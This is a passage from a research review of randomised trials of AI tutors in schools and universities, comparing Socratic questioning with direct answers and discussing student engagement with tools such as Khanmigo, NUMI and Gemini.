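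Students had different tasks in the two experiments. The Turkish students had already been taught a method and needed to practise it. GPT Base could do the practice for them, and the exam tested the skill they had not practised. The Middlebury students were learning new facts and concepts, and an explanation of how CRISPR works contains much of what students need for a test on CRISPR. More than half of the students who were allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts, while 29% asked it to draft text. As a group, the students allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

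The Middlebury students were also older, attended a selective college and had little to gain from finishing early. Contractor and Reyes point out that their experiment held study time roughly constant, whereas students doing ordinary coursework might use AI to finish sooner and learn less overall. No single experiment has varied all these factors, so the type of task is a plausible but unproven explanation.

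Contractor and Reyes also sorted students by how they had used ChatGPT. Those who had it do the work for them submitted better essays at first but lost that advantage within a week, while those who used it to explain things stayed ahead on the tests. This fits the Turkish result, but it is weak evidence because the students chose how to use the AI, as they did in Liu and colleagues' groups. The first category was also small and uncertain, since a research assistant put only seven students in it and a language model sorting the same conversations put 18 there.

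An experiment in Berlin found a similar gain from AI help with reading, but raised doubt about whether restricting that help improves learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study an economics textbook for 25 minutes before a test. Students who could question a GPT-4 tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the book. Students who had to read alone for the first 10 minutes scored 0.13 SD higher than the book-only group, a difference that could have been chance. The delay was meant to make students think for themselves first, and the researchers had predicted it would help, but these students did no better than those who had the tutor throughout. However, the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, and making students wait differs from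 giving them hints.

### What later work has confirmed

Later studies offer stronger evidence that free answers can do harm than that guarded hints are the remedy. In their July version, Contractor and Reyes compared 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD. Some estimates were losses, and these often came from settings where the AI, like GPT Base, could do the practice for the learner.

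The harm may be larger when students use AI for months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county as they took up AI tools at different times. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their monthly exam scores had dropped by 20%. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and with high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

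The drop is close to the 17% in Turkey, but this was not an experiment. Students decided when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. The loss is 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is several times the Turkish effect, which is a reason for caution.

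There is less evidence on the remedy. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites the Turkish result alongside a randomised study by Kestin and colleagues, in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. That tutor had structured content as well as teaching guidance, so the gain can't be attributed to withholding answers. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), a pilot study in programming education, found no difference in assignment performance between students with a scaffolded AI and those with open access. But these students had AI help during the assignments, and the harm in Turkey appeared only after the help was removed.

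Some of the Turkish study's researchers have since run a 12-week training programme with chess clubs. One group received AI tips only when the software chose to give them, while the other could also ask for help at any time. Knowledge at Wharton reports that players who could ask for help improved by 30%, while players who couldn't ask improved by 64%. This supports limiting help on demand, over a much longer period than a 90-minute class. It does not show that questions work better than answers, because both groups received tips.

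## Questions after each mistake, an experiment with 400 adults

Students in the Turkish experiment could message the chatbot before trying a problem, and GPT Tutor did more than ask questions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared asking and telling more directly. Participants had to attempt each problem first. After a mistake, some got Socratic questioning from an AI tutor, and others got the correct answer, with or without an explanation.

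A model can explain an error in one message because it has the problem, the correct answer and the student's answer. Questioning takes several messages, and each time the model has to infer what the student is thinking, often from a few words. If it infers wrongly, it gives a student who is already stuck more questions they can't answer. Asher and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that Socratic tutoring would take much longer than explanations, feel more burdensome and teach people no more.

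### Three fences and four kinds of feedback

Participants had to turn a description of a fence into an equation. In the screening question, a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a straight river, and the river side needs no fence. The fence covers only three sides, so the answer is x + 2y = 200 (or 2x + y = 200, depending on which side is called x). The researchers paid $1 to each of the 470 people who got this right and excluded them from the experiment, so the results apply to people who could not already do the task. The final sample was 400 American adults, recruited online, with an average age of 40.

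They each attempted three practice problems, sketching the fence and then typing an equation. The first was a yard with a gate (2x + 2y − 10 = 500), the second a yard with two internal fences (4x + 2y = 1600), and the third a pen whose sides cost different amounts per foot (12x + 4y = 600). The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of about 100, which differed only in what followed each attempt:

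- **Correct answer:** people saw whether they were right, and the correct equation.
- **Generic explanation:** they also saw a labelled diagram and a pre-written account of why the equation is correct.
- **Personalised explanation:** after a mistake, they also got two or three sentences about their own error from Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's AI models.
- **Socratic tutoring:** they entered a chat with the same model, which had the correct equation and the generic explanation in its prompt, and instructions to withhold the equation.

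Ordinary code checked each equation, so the tutor did not have to judge the algebra. While the equation was wrong, the tutor had to reply with guiding questions, in two to four sentences. It could show the diagram if someone seemed unable to picture the fence. If the equation was still wrong after six replies, the tutor's instructions changed, and it had to state the correct equation and explain it. When someone got the equation right, the tutor had to confirm it, briefly explain why it worked, and stop without asking a follow-up question.

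### The dog daycare problem

The first practice problem describes a dog daycare with 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. In a chat that Asher and colleagues published, a participant began with x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one of the two sides of length x. If x were 100 feet, the equation would make y 200 feet, and the yard would need 590 feet of fence.

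The tutor first removed the difficult part of the problem by asking what the perimeter would be if there were no gate. The participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500. This showed that the participant knew how to find the perimeter of a rectangle, so the mistake had something to do with the gate.

The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing. The participant went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained that the side with the gate was not needed, so one x should be removed. The question did not fix the mistake, but the answer showed that the participant had made it by treating the gate as if it took up the entire side. A personalised explanation written from the first equation alone could have pointed out the missing x, but any reason it gave for the mistake would have been a guess.

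Finally, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only a 10-foot section of it, and how to write the length of that side with just the opening subtracted. The participant answered 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The last question was a strong hint, like Socrates' question about the diagonal, because only one of the two options fits a 10-foot gate. But the participant still turned the idea into an equation without having seen the answer.

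### Better on the skills people had practised

People in the Socratic group made 206 errors and, with the tutor's help, reached a correct equation after 131 of them (64%). Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one about a yard with two gates. The fourth had a missing side, as in the screening question, and the fifth combined missing sides, a gate and costs. The markers did not know which group people were in and gave partial credit for equations that were nearly right.

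| Feedback | Practice time | Practised skills | Missing side | Combined problem | Frustration (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 min | 41% | 66% | 46% | 3.1 |
| Generic explanation | 6.8 min | 48% | 64% | 41% | 3.2 |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 min | 42% | 60% | 36% | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutoring | 13.3 min | 54% | 66% | 42% | 2.5 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups, or 0.24 SD. The researchers had predicted no difference, so they are unlikely to have designed the experiment to favour the tutor. The evidence is still weak, with a p-value of .048. If the two methods taught equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost 5% of the time. Most of the gap also comes from the weak results of the personalised explanation group. The Socratic group scored only 6 points higher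 than the generic explanation group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

Socratic tutoring showed no advantage on the other two questions. On the combined problem, people who had seen only the correct answers had the highest average, although the differences between groups were not significant. On the missing-side question, all four groups did far better than on the screening question, where the average score had been 15%. Asher and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice with feedback. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because they had selected people who had just got such a question wrong, including anyone who had been careless. Every group had practice, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to it.

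People rated explanations as more helpful than the bare answer, but did not learn reliably more from them. Personalised explanations were no better than generic ones. The personalised text was added to the generic explanation, so it may have been redundant or just more to read. Asher and colleagues also suggest that beginners may not know enough to use an explanation. This fits cognitive load theory. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark used that theory to argue for telling beginners more, but here it supports breaking the problem into smaller questions.

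The researchers were also wrong about how Socratic tutoring would feel. People in the Socratic group found the practice less frustrating (by 0.39 SD), less draining and effortful (0.38 SD) and more interesting (0.38 SD) than people in the explanation groups did, even though it took nearly twice as long. The reduction in perceived effort was largest for people who had done worst on the screening question. The ratings cover only people who finished, and the longer Socratic sessions gave annoyed people more time to quit, but the four groups ended up almost equal in size.

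The Socratic group was also 0.52 SD more confident that the session had prepared them well for the test. That difference is about twice their advantage on the practised skills, and they had no advantage on the other two questions.

### Extra time and extra attempts

The Socratic group spent about six minutes longer on practice than the others. In that time, people who saw only the correct answers could have done roughly three more problems. If those problems had raised their scores by 13 points, they would have caught up with the Socratic group. Asher and colleagues expect that questioning would still work better for people with large knowledge gaps if practice time were equal, but they have not tested this.

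Only the Socratic group returned to a problem after getting it wrong, while the others read their feedback and moved on. Telling people that they were wrong and asking them to try again might have had some of the same benefit, and software can do that without AI. The tutor also broke problems into smaller parts, responded to each person's reasoning and kept a friendly tone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test these features separately and propose doing so, for example with questions written in advance for common mistakes. If those questions worked as well, schools could save the 12 cents per person that the AI tutor cost.

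The researchers think people learn by attempting a problem, making an error, answering smaller questions about it and trying again until they succeed. They expect this cycle to help most with problems that are too hard to solve alone but manageable in parts.

As support, they point out that people in the Socratic group who corrected more of their errors did better on the test. Among people who had got the same number of problems right at the first attempt, each corrected error was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the practised skills. But someone who quickly understands the point of a question will probably correct more mistakes and score higher on a test, even if correcting them taught that person nothing.

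### Hints, human tutors and AI in UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that used a similar cycle with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online mathematics platform with multiple-choice questions. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint about their mistake or a chat with a tutor, and then tried the question again. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching and prompted to use Socratic questioning. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

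| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat helped pupils reach the right answer on the second try far more than hints did. The gap was much smaller in the next unit, where pupils faced a new question without help. The second try came straight after a conversation about the same question, so it was close to answering with help.

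LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors in the next unit is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The lead also reflects the work of LearnLM's supervisors, who changed about a quarter of its messages, most often to adjust the pace so that pupils did not become exasperated. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM proposed to "dig a little deeper". Asher and colleagues prevented this by making their tutor stop at the correct equation, which may be one reason their participants were less frustrated. Their participants were also paid adults, who may have more patience than 14-year-olds in a mathematics lesson.

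### Guided steps or worked solutions in Tennessee

Asher and colleagues tested people within minutes of the practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that tested students a week later. It involved nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish study. Students spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform the team had built for the experiment, with videos and practice questions.

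The researchers randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. When one of these students made a mistake, the tutor automatically named the likely misconception and went through the solution one step at a time, asking a short question at each step. After later mistakes, the student sometimes got a worked solution instead. Students with the tutor could also click a "Help me get started" button before an attempt, which offered a choice of two possible first steps. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after every mistake.

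A second random assignment put some students under a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers expected the tutor to be more useful under this rule because students could not skip ahead after a mistake. A third assignment decided which of two topics each student practised. The test a week later had two questions on each topic, so the researchers could compare results on the practised topic with results on the other.

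Among students under the mastery rule, the tutor made recovery from mistakes more accurate but slower. After a mistake, students got the next attempt right about 40% of the time with the tutor and 32% without it. Students with the tutor needed an average of 2.2 attempts to get another answer right, compared with 3.2 without it, but took about 8 minutes instead of 5.

Part of this came from the button rather than the walk-throughs. Students who got the first question wrong were 4.3 percentage points more likely to get the second right if they had the tutor, but Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that the button accounts for most of that. For students who got the second question wrong, the advantage on the third was 9.4 points. Even under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions about the button, 5.9 points remained, so the walk-throughs seem to have helped too.

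A week later, little of this advantage was left. On the question matching the first exercise they had practised, 40.2% of mastery students with the tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .065). The primary outcome in the analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), was instead the gap between practised and unpractised topics over all four questions. The tutor widened that gap by only 0.03 questions, well within the range of chance. The plan is dated 9 April, about a week after the test, and lists recovery from mistakes as exploratory.

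This experiment comes closer than Asher and colleagues' to giving both groups equal time. Mastery students spent about 17 minutes on the first exercise with the tutor and 16 without it, but got through about 7 questions with it and 10 without. A week later, students who had answered guided questions on fewer problems had similar results to those who had read worked solutions to more. But neither group had learned much from a single lesson, and a four-question test could easily miss a small benefit.

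Oreopoulos and colleagues found a clearer gain of 5.9 points on the topics they classed as more difficult, and none on the easier ones. That would fit the idea that questions help most when students are stuck, but it is doubtful that difficulty explains the result, because students without the tutor did better on the test questions for the "difficult" topics (44% correct) than on those for the easier ones (30%). The website was slow in the first two days, which may have reduced the tutor's benefit because students using it had to wait for its replies.

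Success during practice may not be a reliable sign of learning. Among students without the tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who got three in a row right on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, but students under the rule did no better a week later. Some may have forgotten what they had understood, and others may have reached three in a row through repetition or lucky guesses. Asher and colleagues attribute their own result partly to requiring people to keep trying until they succeed, but in Tennessee that requirement alone had no lasting effect.

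## Khanmigo in Tennessee, where students seldom took up the questions

NUMI's tutor started a conversation whenever a student made a mistake, but many AI tutors wait for students to open a chat and ask for help. One of the best known is Khanmigo, which belongs to Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and practice exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tracks Khanmigo's use over two school years in the Tennessee district where the NUMI experiment also took place. Students who practised on Khan Academy improved slightly more in mathematics than those who didn't. But they seldom used Khanmigo, so its questions probably had little to do with the improvement.

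### Two years of remedial sessions

The trial took place in 18 middle schools, during sessions for students below grade level in mathematics. Schools schedule these sessions daily, for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions on Khan Academy. The trial included 53 grade-level clusters, 28 with Khan Academy and 25 without, and nearly 2,500 students over the two years.

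Khan Academy matched the exercises to each student's latest scores on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. Students could open Khanmigo from the exercise page by clicking an icon or choosing a ready-made prompt such as "Help me check my answer." It replied with hints, questions and small steps, and its settings stopped it from giving answers.

In the other grades, teachers continued their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice software. In 14 of the 18 schools, these sessions included at least some software. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can measure the effect of the whole package but can't isolate what the tutor added.

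### Gains that practice alone could explain

The programme raised MAP scores by about 0.06 SD per school year on average, though this estimate was only marginally significant. There was almost no effect in the first year (0.02 SD), but the effect in the second year was about 0.08 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's state test as a main outcome, but their August 2026 paper does not yet include the results. The state test results will be a useful check, because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose exercises and the practice may suit that test particularly well.

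These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include many students who were no longer attending. Students left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, and in the second year the average student in the Khan Academy grades attended for only about 60% of the time. Adjusting the second-year effect for this gives an estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. That estimate assumes students kept none of the benefit after leaving, and it is too high if they kept some.

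To judge how much of the gain came from Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain with an earlier estimate for Khan Academy's exercises alone, from a study Oreopoulos co-wrote. As Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains, that study looked at whether students' scores rose when they moved to classrooms that used the site more. It estimated that each hour of practice over the year raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that were most efficient at turning practice into mastered skills. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, the exercises alone would produce a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, and the measured gain was 0.08 SD.

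The Tennessee gain is near the top of that range, although the earlier study found that weaker students gained less per hour than others. Oreopoulos and Low credit the structured, supervised sessions. Khanmigo may also have contributed a little, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Among the students who had Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills per week improved more on MAP. Those who chatted with Khanmigo more often did not improve more once the researchers accounted for the number of skills they mastered. This is limited evidence against the tutor, because accounting for skills would hide any improvement that came from Khanmigo helping students master them.

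Supervised practice can have large effects. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) found that supervision in India raised weekly use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes and mathematics scores by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

### What students typed

For the second year of the Tennessee trial, the researchers could match the messages of 563 students to the exercises they were working on. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student sent one on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. These figures count clicks on ready-made prompts as messages.

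Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five kinds. The examples are their paraphrases:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a ready-made prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
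| Unrelated to the task | 9.3% | a request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The 14.5% figure probably understates how much students were thinking. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that a tutor that asks small questions will get short answers. The student who typed "6 x 8" had given 48 as the answer to a problem about a triangle, and Khanmigo had asked where the number came from. The reply showed that the student had calculated the area of a rectangle and had not halved it.

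The stronger finding is that students rarely started a conversation. When they did so in a session that included a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

### Why students did not ask

To get help from a tutor that waits to be asked, a student has to notice that they need it, decide that asking is worth the effort and work out what to say. Suppose a student multiplies out 3(x − 4) as 3x − 4 and so gets the wrong value for x. The software marks the answer wrong, but the student may think the brackets were fine and look for the mistake elsewhere. A teacher reading the work could ask about the brackets straight away, but the student is unlikely to ask about them, because noticing that the brackets are the problem is most of what they need to learn.

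Khan Academy's staff have come to a similar view. Chief learning officer Kristen DiCerbo said, "Students aren't great at asking questions well," in *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, an April 2026 story by the education news site Chalkbeat, published by WSB-TV. Kristen Musall, an Indiana geometry teacher who tried Khanmigo when it launched, told Chalkbeat that it doesn't necessarily help students who haven't engaged with the material enough to know what they are looking for. Her students were also frustrated that it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer.

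Difficulty with wording can't be the whole explanation, though. The Tennessee students could click "Help me solve this" without typing anything, and in most sessions they didn't. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that students stick to routines, avoid seeking help and give too much weight to the immediate effort. One student asked Khanmigo for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong. A tutor that replies with more questions gives such a student more work. Students might have made more use of a tutor that gave answers, but the trial did not include one.

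Halfway through the second year, on 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded, so students no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. They could only compare the periods before and after the switch, and an open chat window prompts students much less than a question about a mistake they have just made. Still, if having to click had been the main obstacle, students should have sent messages more often.

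Oreopoulos and Low conclude that student engagement is the main limit on AI tutoring in schools. Their evidence shows that engagement was low, but not that raising it would have raised scores. They cite an experiment in American elementary schools in which human tutors got students to use an AI literacy platform more without improving their achievement. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a summary of a research brief, also reports that adding human oversight to AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement. NUMI's tutor, which students did not have to seek out, also had little measurable effect on the test a week later.

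### The "non-event" and the redesign

OpenAI approached Khan Academy in the summer of 2022, a few months before releasing ChatGPT, and later gave it early access to GPT-4. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023. In a TED talk that year, its founder, Sal Khan, predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student a personal tutor.

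Three years later, Khan told Chalkbeat, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo. The 96% figure from Tennessee is much higher, but it includes anyone who sent at least one message during a year of supervised sessions.

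Critics took Khan's remarks as an admission of defeat. Meyer declared in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that the idea of software tutoring as well as people do was dead. Khan replied to such readings in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, saying that he had been talking only about the first version and that it had worked as designed for students who engaged with it.

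Khan was more positive about the Tennessee trial, which his organisation did not run. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he accepts that students seldom used Khanmigo, but argues that 0.14 SD is the most important result. He fairly points out that most schools in the comparison used other educational software, so the trial measured Khan Academy against realistic alternatives.

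However, he also says that the researchers got the 0.14 SD by isolating the students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, when they got it by scaling up the effect on everyone, including those who had left. When they restricted their analysis to students still in the sessions, the average effect per term was 0.039 SD, almost the same as the 0.040 SD for the full sample. Oreopoulos and Low consider the restricted comparison biased against the programme, because students who did well tended to leave, but it does not support the idea that those who stayed gained far more.

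In January 2025, well before the trial ended, Khan Academy decided to rebuild Khanmigo. It tested the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during the 2025–26 school year and planned to give it to all its partner districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo now appears as part of the practice, offers help without being asked and prompts students to explain how they reached an answer.

The new version also tells students more. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, the original rule that Khanmigo should never give students the answer was meant to protect productive struggle, but classroom use showed that the rule "needed more nuance". Before a student submits an answer, Khanmigo still offers only encouragement and gentle hints. After a mistake, it can be more direct and walk the student through the work. The productive failure experiments also put the attempt before the explanation.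 Because Khan Academy changed both who starts the conversation and how much the tutor tells students, it will be hard to know which change was responsible if students learn more from the new version.

### A Maryland assistant that mostly answered

A trial at the University of Maryland found much worse results, but it tested a different kind of assistant. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose half of the 30 to add the university's Virtual Study Assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on each course's materials.

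Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower than students without it. Their participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD and marginally significant. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

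By default, the assistant was in direct-instruction mode and gave students answers, but instructors could switch it to tutor mode, which guided students towards an answer. Few instructors changed the setting, and only two had tutor mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, a notice inviting instructors to take part, described the assistant as "a chatbot that answers student questions". The trial therefore shows almost nothing about Socratic questioning, and the researchers caution that it does not establish the effects of more scaffolded AI tutoring.

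*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, isn't good evidence against direct answers either, because so few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If those who opened it accounted for the entire effect, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average and their participation by 6 SD, which is not believable. Bartanen argues that the results "lack face validity". He also objects to calling the assistant a tutor, as the working paper's title does.

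If the effect is real, most of it must have come from something other than students' use of the assistant. Liu, Sweet and colleagues point to the wider AI environment, and students had other AI tools. An official assistant might, for instance, have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. The result could also reflect differences between instructors, who may vary in how strictly they grade and how many online activities they set. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but with only 15 instructors in each group, and fewer in the same-course comparison, a few unusual instructors could strongly affect the result.

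The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned the research and co-wrote the paper, told the news site Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study." *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

Most students ignored Maryland's assistant even though it readily gave answers, so a refusal to give answers can't be the only reason students neglect a tutor. Undergraduates with ChatGPT on their phones may also have needed a university chatbot less than Tennessee's middle-schoolers needed Khanmigo.

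Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a mathematics website called Goblins, which 6,000 middle-schoolers in Arizona could use in 2025–26. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week on it. Liu suspects that they liked talking aloud to the AI tutor, which appeared as a cartoon version of their teacher. Barshay thinks it may also have helped that teachers chose and assigned the problems. But the figure counts problems solved rather than conversations with the tutor, and only 6% of the students used the site for half an hour a week.

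## Gemini in Sierra Leone, with questions inside teacher-led lessons

Students often ignore an AI tutor if they can, as Khan Academy found with Khanmigo. A teacher can address this by making the tutor part of the lesson. Google, which sells the Gemini chatbot, tested this approach in Sierra Leone with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who are learning the least. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Classes that used Gemini in about half of their lessons improved more than classes that had their usual lessons without AI. Gemini mostly replied with questions, but the trial can't show whether the questions caused the larger improvement, because it didn't include classes using an AI that gave answers instead.

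### A lesson in four steps

The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half of the seventh- and eighth-grade classes to use Gemini. Many teachers taught classes in both groups. All of them attended the same one-day training before they knew which classes would get Gemini, so the training alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

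Teachers learned to run each Gemini lesson in four steps:

1. The teacher introduces the learning objectives and checks what students already know.
2. Students work on the topic with Gemini in pairs.
3. The class discusses what the pairs have learned.
4. The teacher sums up the main points.

Teachers also had to prepare the conversations by writing an opening prompt for students to type, which might mention the students' grade and country so that Gemini could adjust its replies. They wrote the beginnings of questions on the board for students who didn't know what to ask. Not knowing what to ask had been one of the obstacles for Khanmigo's users.

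Each pair shared a tablet or a computer. One student, the "driver", typed, while the other, the "navigator", took notes and helped think through the questions. They swapped roles every lesson. Teachers walked around helping pairs who were stuck, and a field monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical faults.

The researchers set every student account to Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that Google designed to build understanding rather than give answers. They asked teachers to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics periods, or 12 hours over eight weeks.

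### How large the gain was

Being in a Gemini class raised test scores by 0.258 SD, an intention-to-treat effect based on the 1,423 students who took tests both before and after the trial. Google had an interest in the result, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The researchers had also registered their analysis plan in advance.

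The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. The trial had many students, but the researchers randomised only 48 classes, so a few unusually good or bad classes could have changed the result considerably. The Gemini classes also started slightly behind. Without an adjustment for earlier scores, the estimated gain is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. This adjustment is standard, but the evidence would be stronger if the result didn't depend on it.

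*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), a Google announcement, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, achieved in eight weeks. These are years of progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students' scores rise by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. Classes without Gemini made almost no measurable progress during the trial (0.007 SD), so a school with more effective lessons might gain much less from using it.

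According to attendance records, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours the researchers had requested. Ghahramani contrasts this with the 5% of students who typically use voluntary educational software as intended. But Gemini wasn't voluntary for these students, because their teachers scheduled it and handed out the devices. The 69% figure mainly shows that teachers were willing to run the lessons. That still matters, because they chose to give Gemini more time than the researchers had requested.

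*Teaching with Gemini* also gives a larger effect, 0.380 SD, for students who reached 12 hours. The researchers calculated it by assuming that students with fewer hours learned nothing extra, so it is probably too high. They got their figure of 0.016 SD per hour by spreading the overall gain across the hours of use, so it doesn't show that classes with more hours learned more.

Some classes may have spent more time on mathematics than others. The average Gemini class used it for about 15 hours, but some logged more than double the 12 hours requested. Four 45-minute periods a week come to 24 hours over eight weeks, so those classes probably used Gemini outside their normal mathematics periods. However, one teacher described organising extra sessions for a class without Gemini, which would have reduced the measured gain.

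### Larger gains for stronger students

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. For each additional standard deviation that a student scored on the first test, the estimated effect of Gemini was 0.195 SD larger. The difference between the two grades was even more striking:

| Students | Estimated effect of Gemini lessons |
|---|---|
| One SD below average on the first test | +0.06 SD |
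| Average on the first test | +0.25 SD |
| One SD above average on the first test | +0.45 SD |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
| Grade 8 | +0.35 SD |

Seventh-graders with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the trial had only 16 seventh-grade classes, too few for much confidence in a small negative effect. The safer conclusion is that grade 7 showed no sign of a benefit and that the overall gain came from grade 8. *Teaching with Gemini* discusses the advantage for stronger students in its main text but reports the results by grade level only in an appendix.

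The two patterns may be the same one, because both grades took the same tests and eighth-graders, who study the same topics again in more depth, presumably tended to score higher at the start. The researchers analysed starting scores and grade level separately, so it is unclear whether strong seventh-graders or weak eighth-graders gained anything.

Either way, the results fit the idea that a question is most useful to someone with a reasonable chance of answering it. One teacher said some students didn't know their multiplication tables, and a student who can't multiply will get little from being asked for the next step in a ratio problem. Asher and colleagues expected questioning to help most when people have large gaps in their knowledge, but their participants were adults who could read the questions easily and got the solution in the end.

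Weak reading is another possible explanation. In focus groups after the trial, 11 teachers said weak reading and writing got in the way. Some students copied the question from the board incorrectly, and three teachers said Gemini's replies were too long for their students. One teacher saw Gemini teach the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, after a student accepted its offer to switch. But students' scores on an English reading test did not predict how much they gained from Gemini. This is evidence against the explanation, though perhaps not strong evidence. Another teacher said only a few students could read well, and the difference between weak and very weak readers may not matter much.

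Working in pairs could also have favoured stronger students. Nine teachers described deliberately pairing a strong student with a weaker one. The stronger student may have done most of the reasoning, and may also have learned by explaining it to their partner. One way to test this would be to give each student a tablet, which several teachers requested for other reasons.

The researchers acknowledge that the lessons widened the gap between students, and say they want to narrow it. But the comparison was with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that explained everything would have widened the gap more or less.

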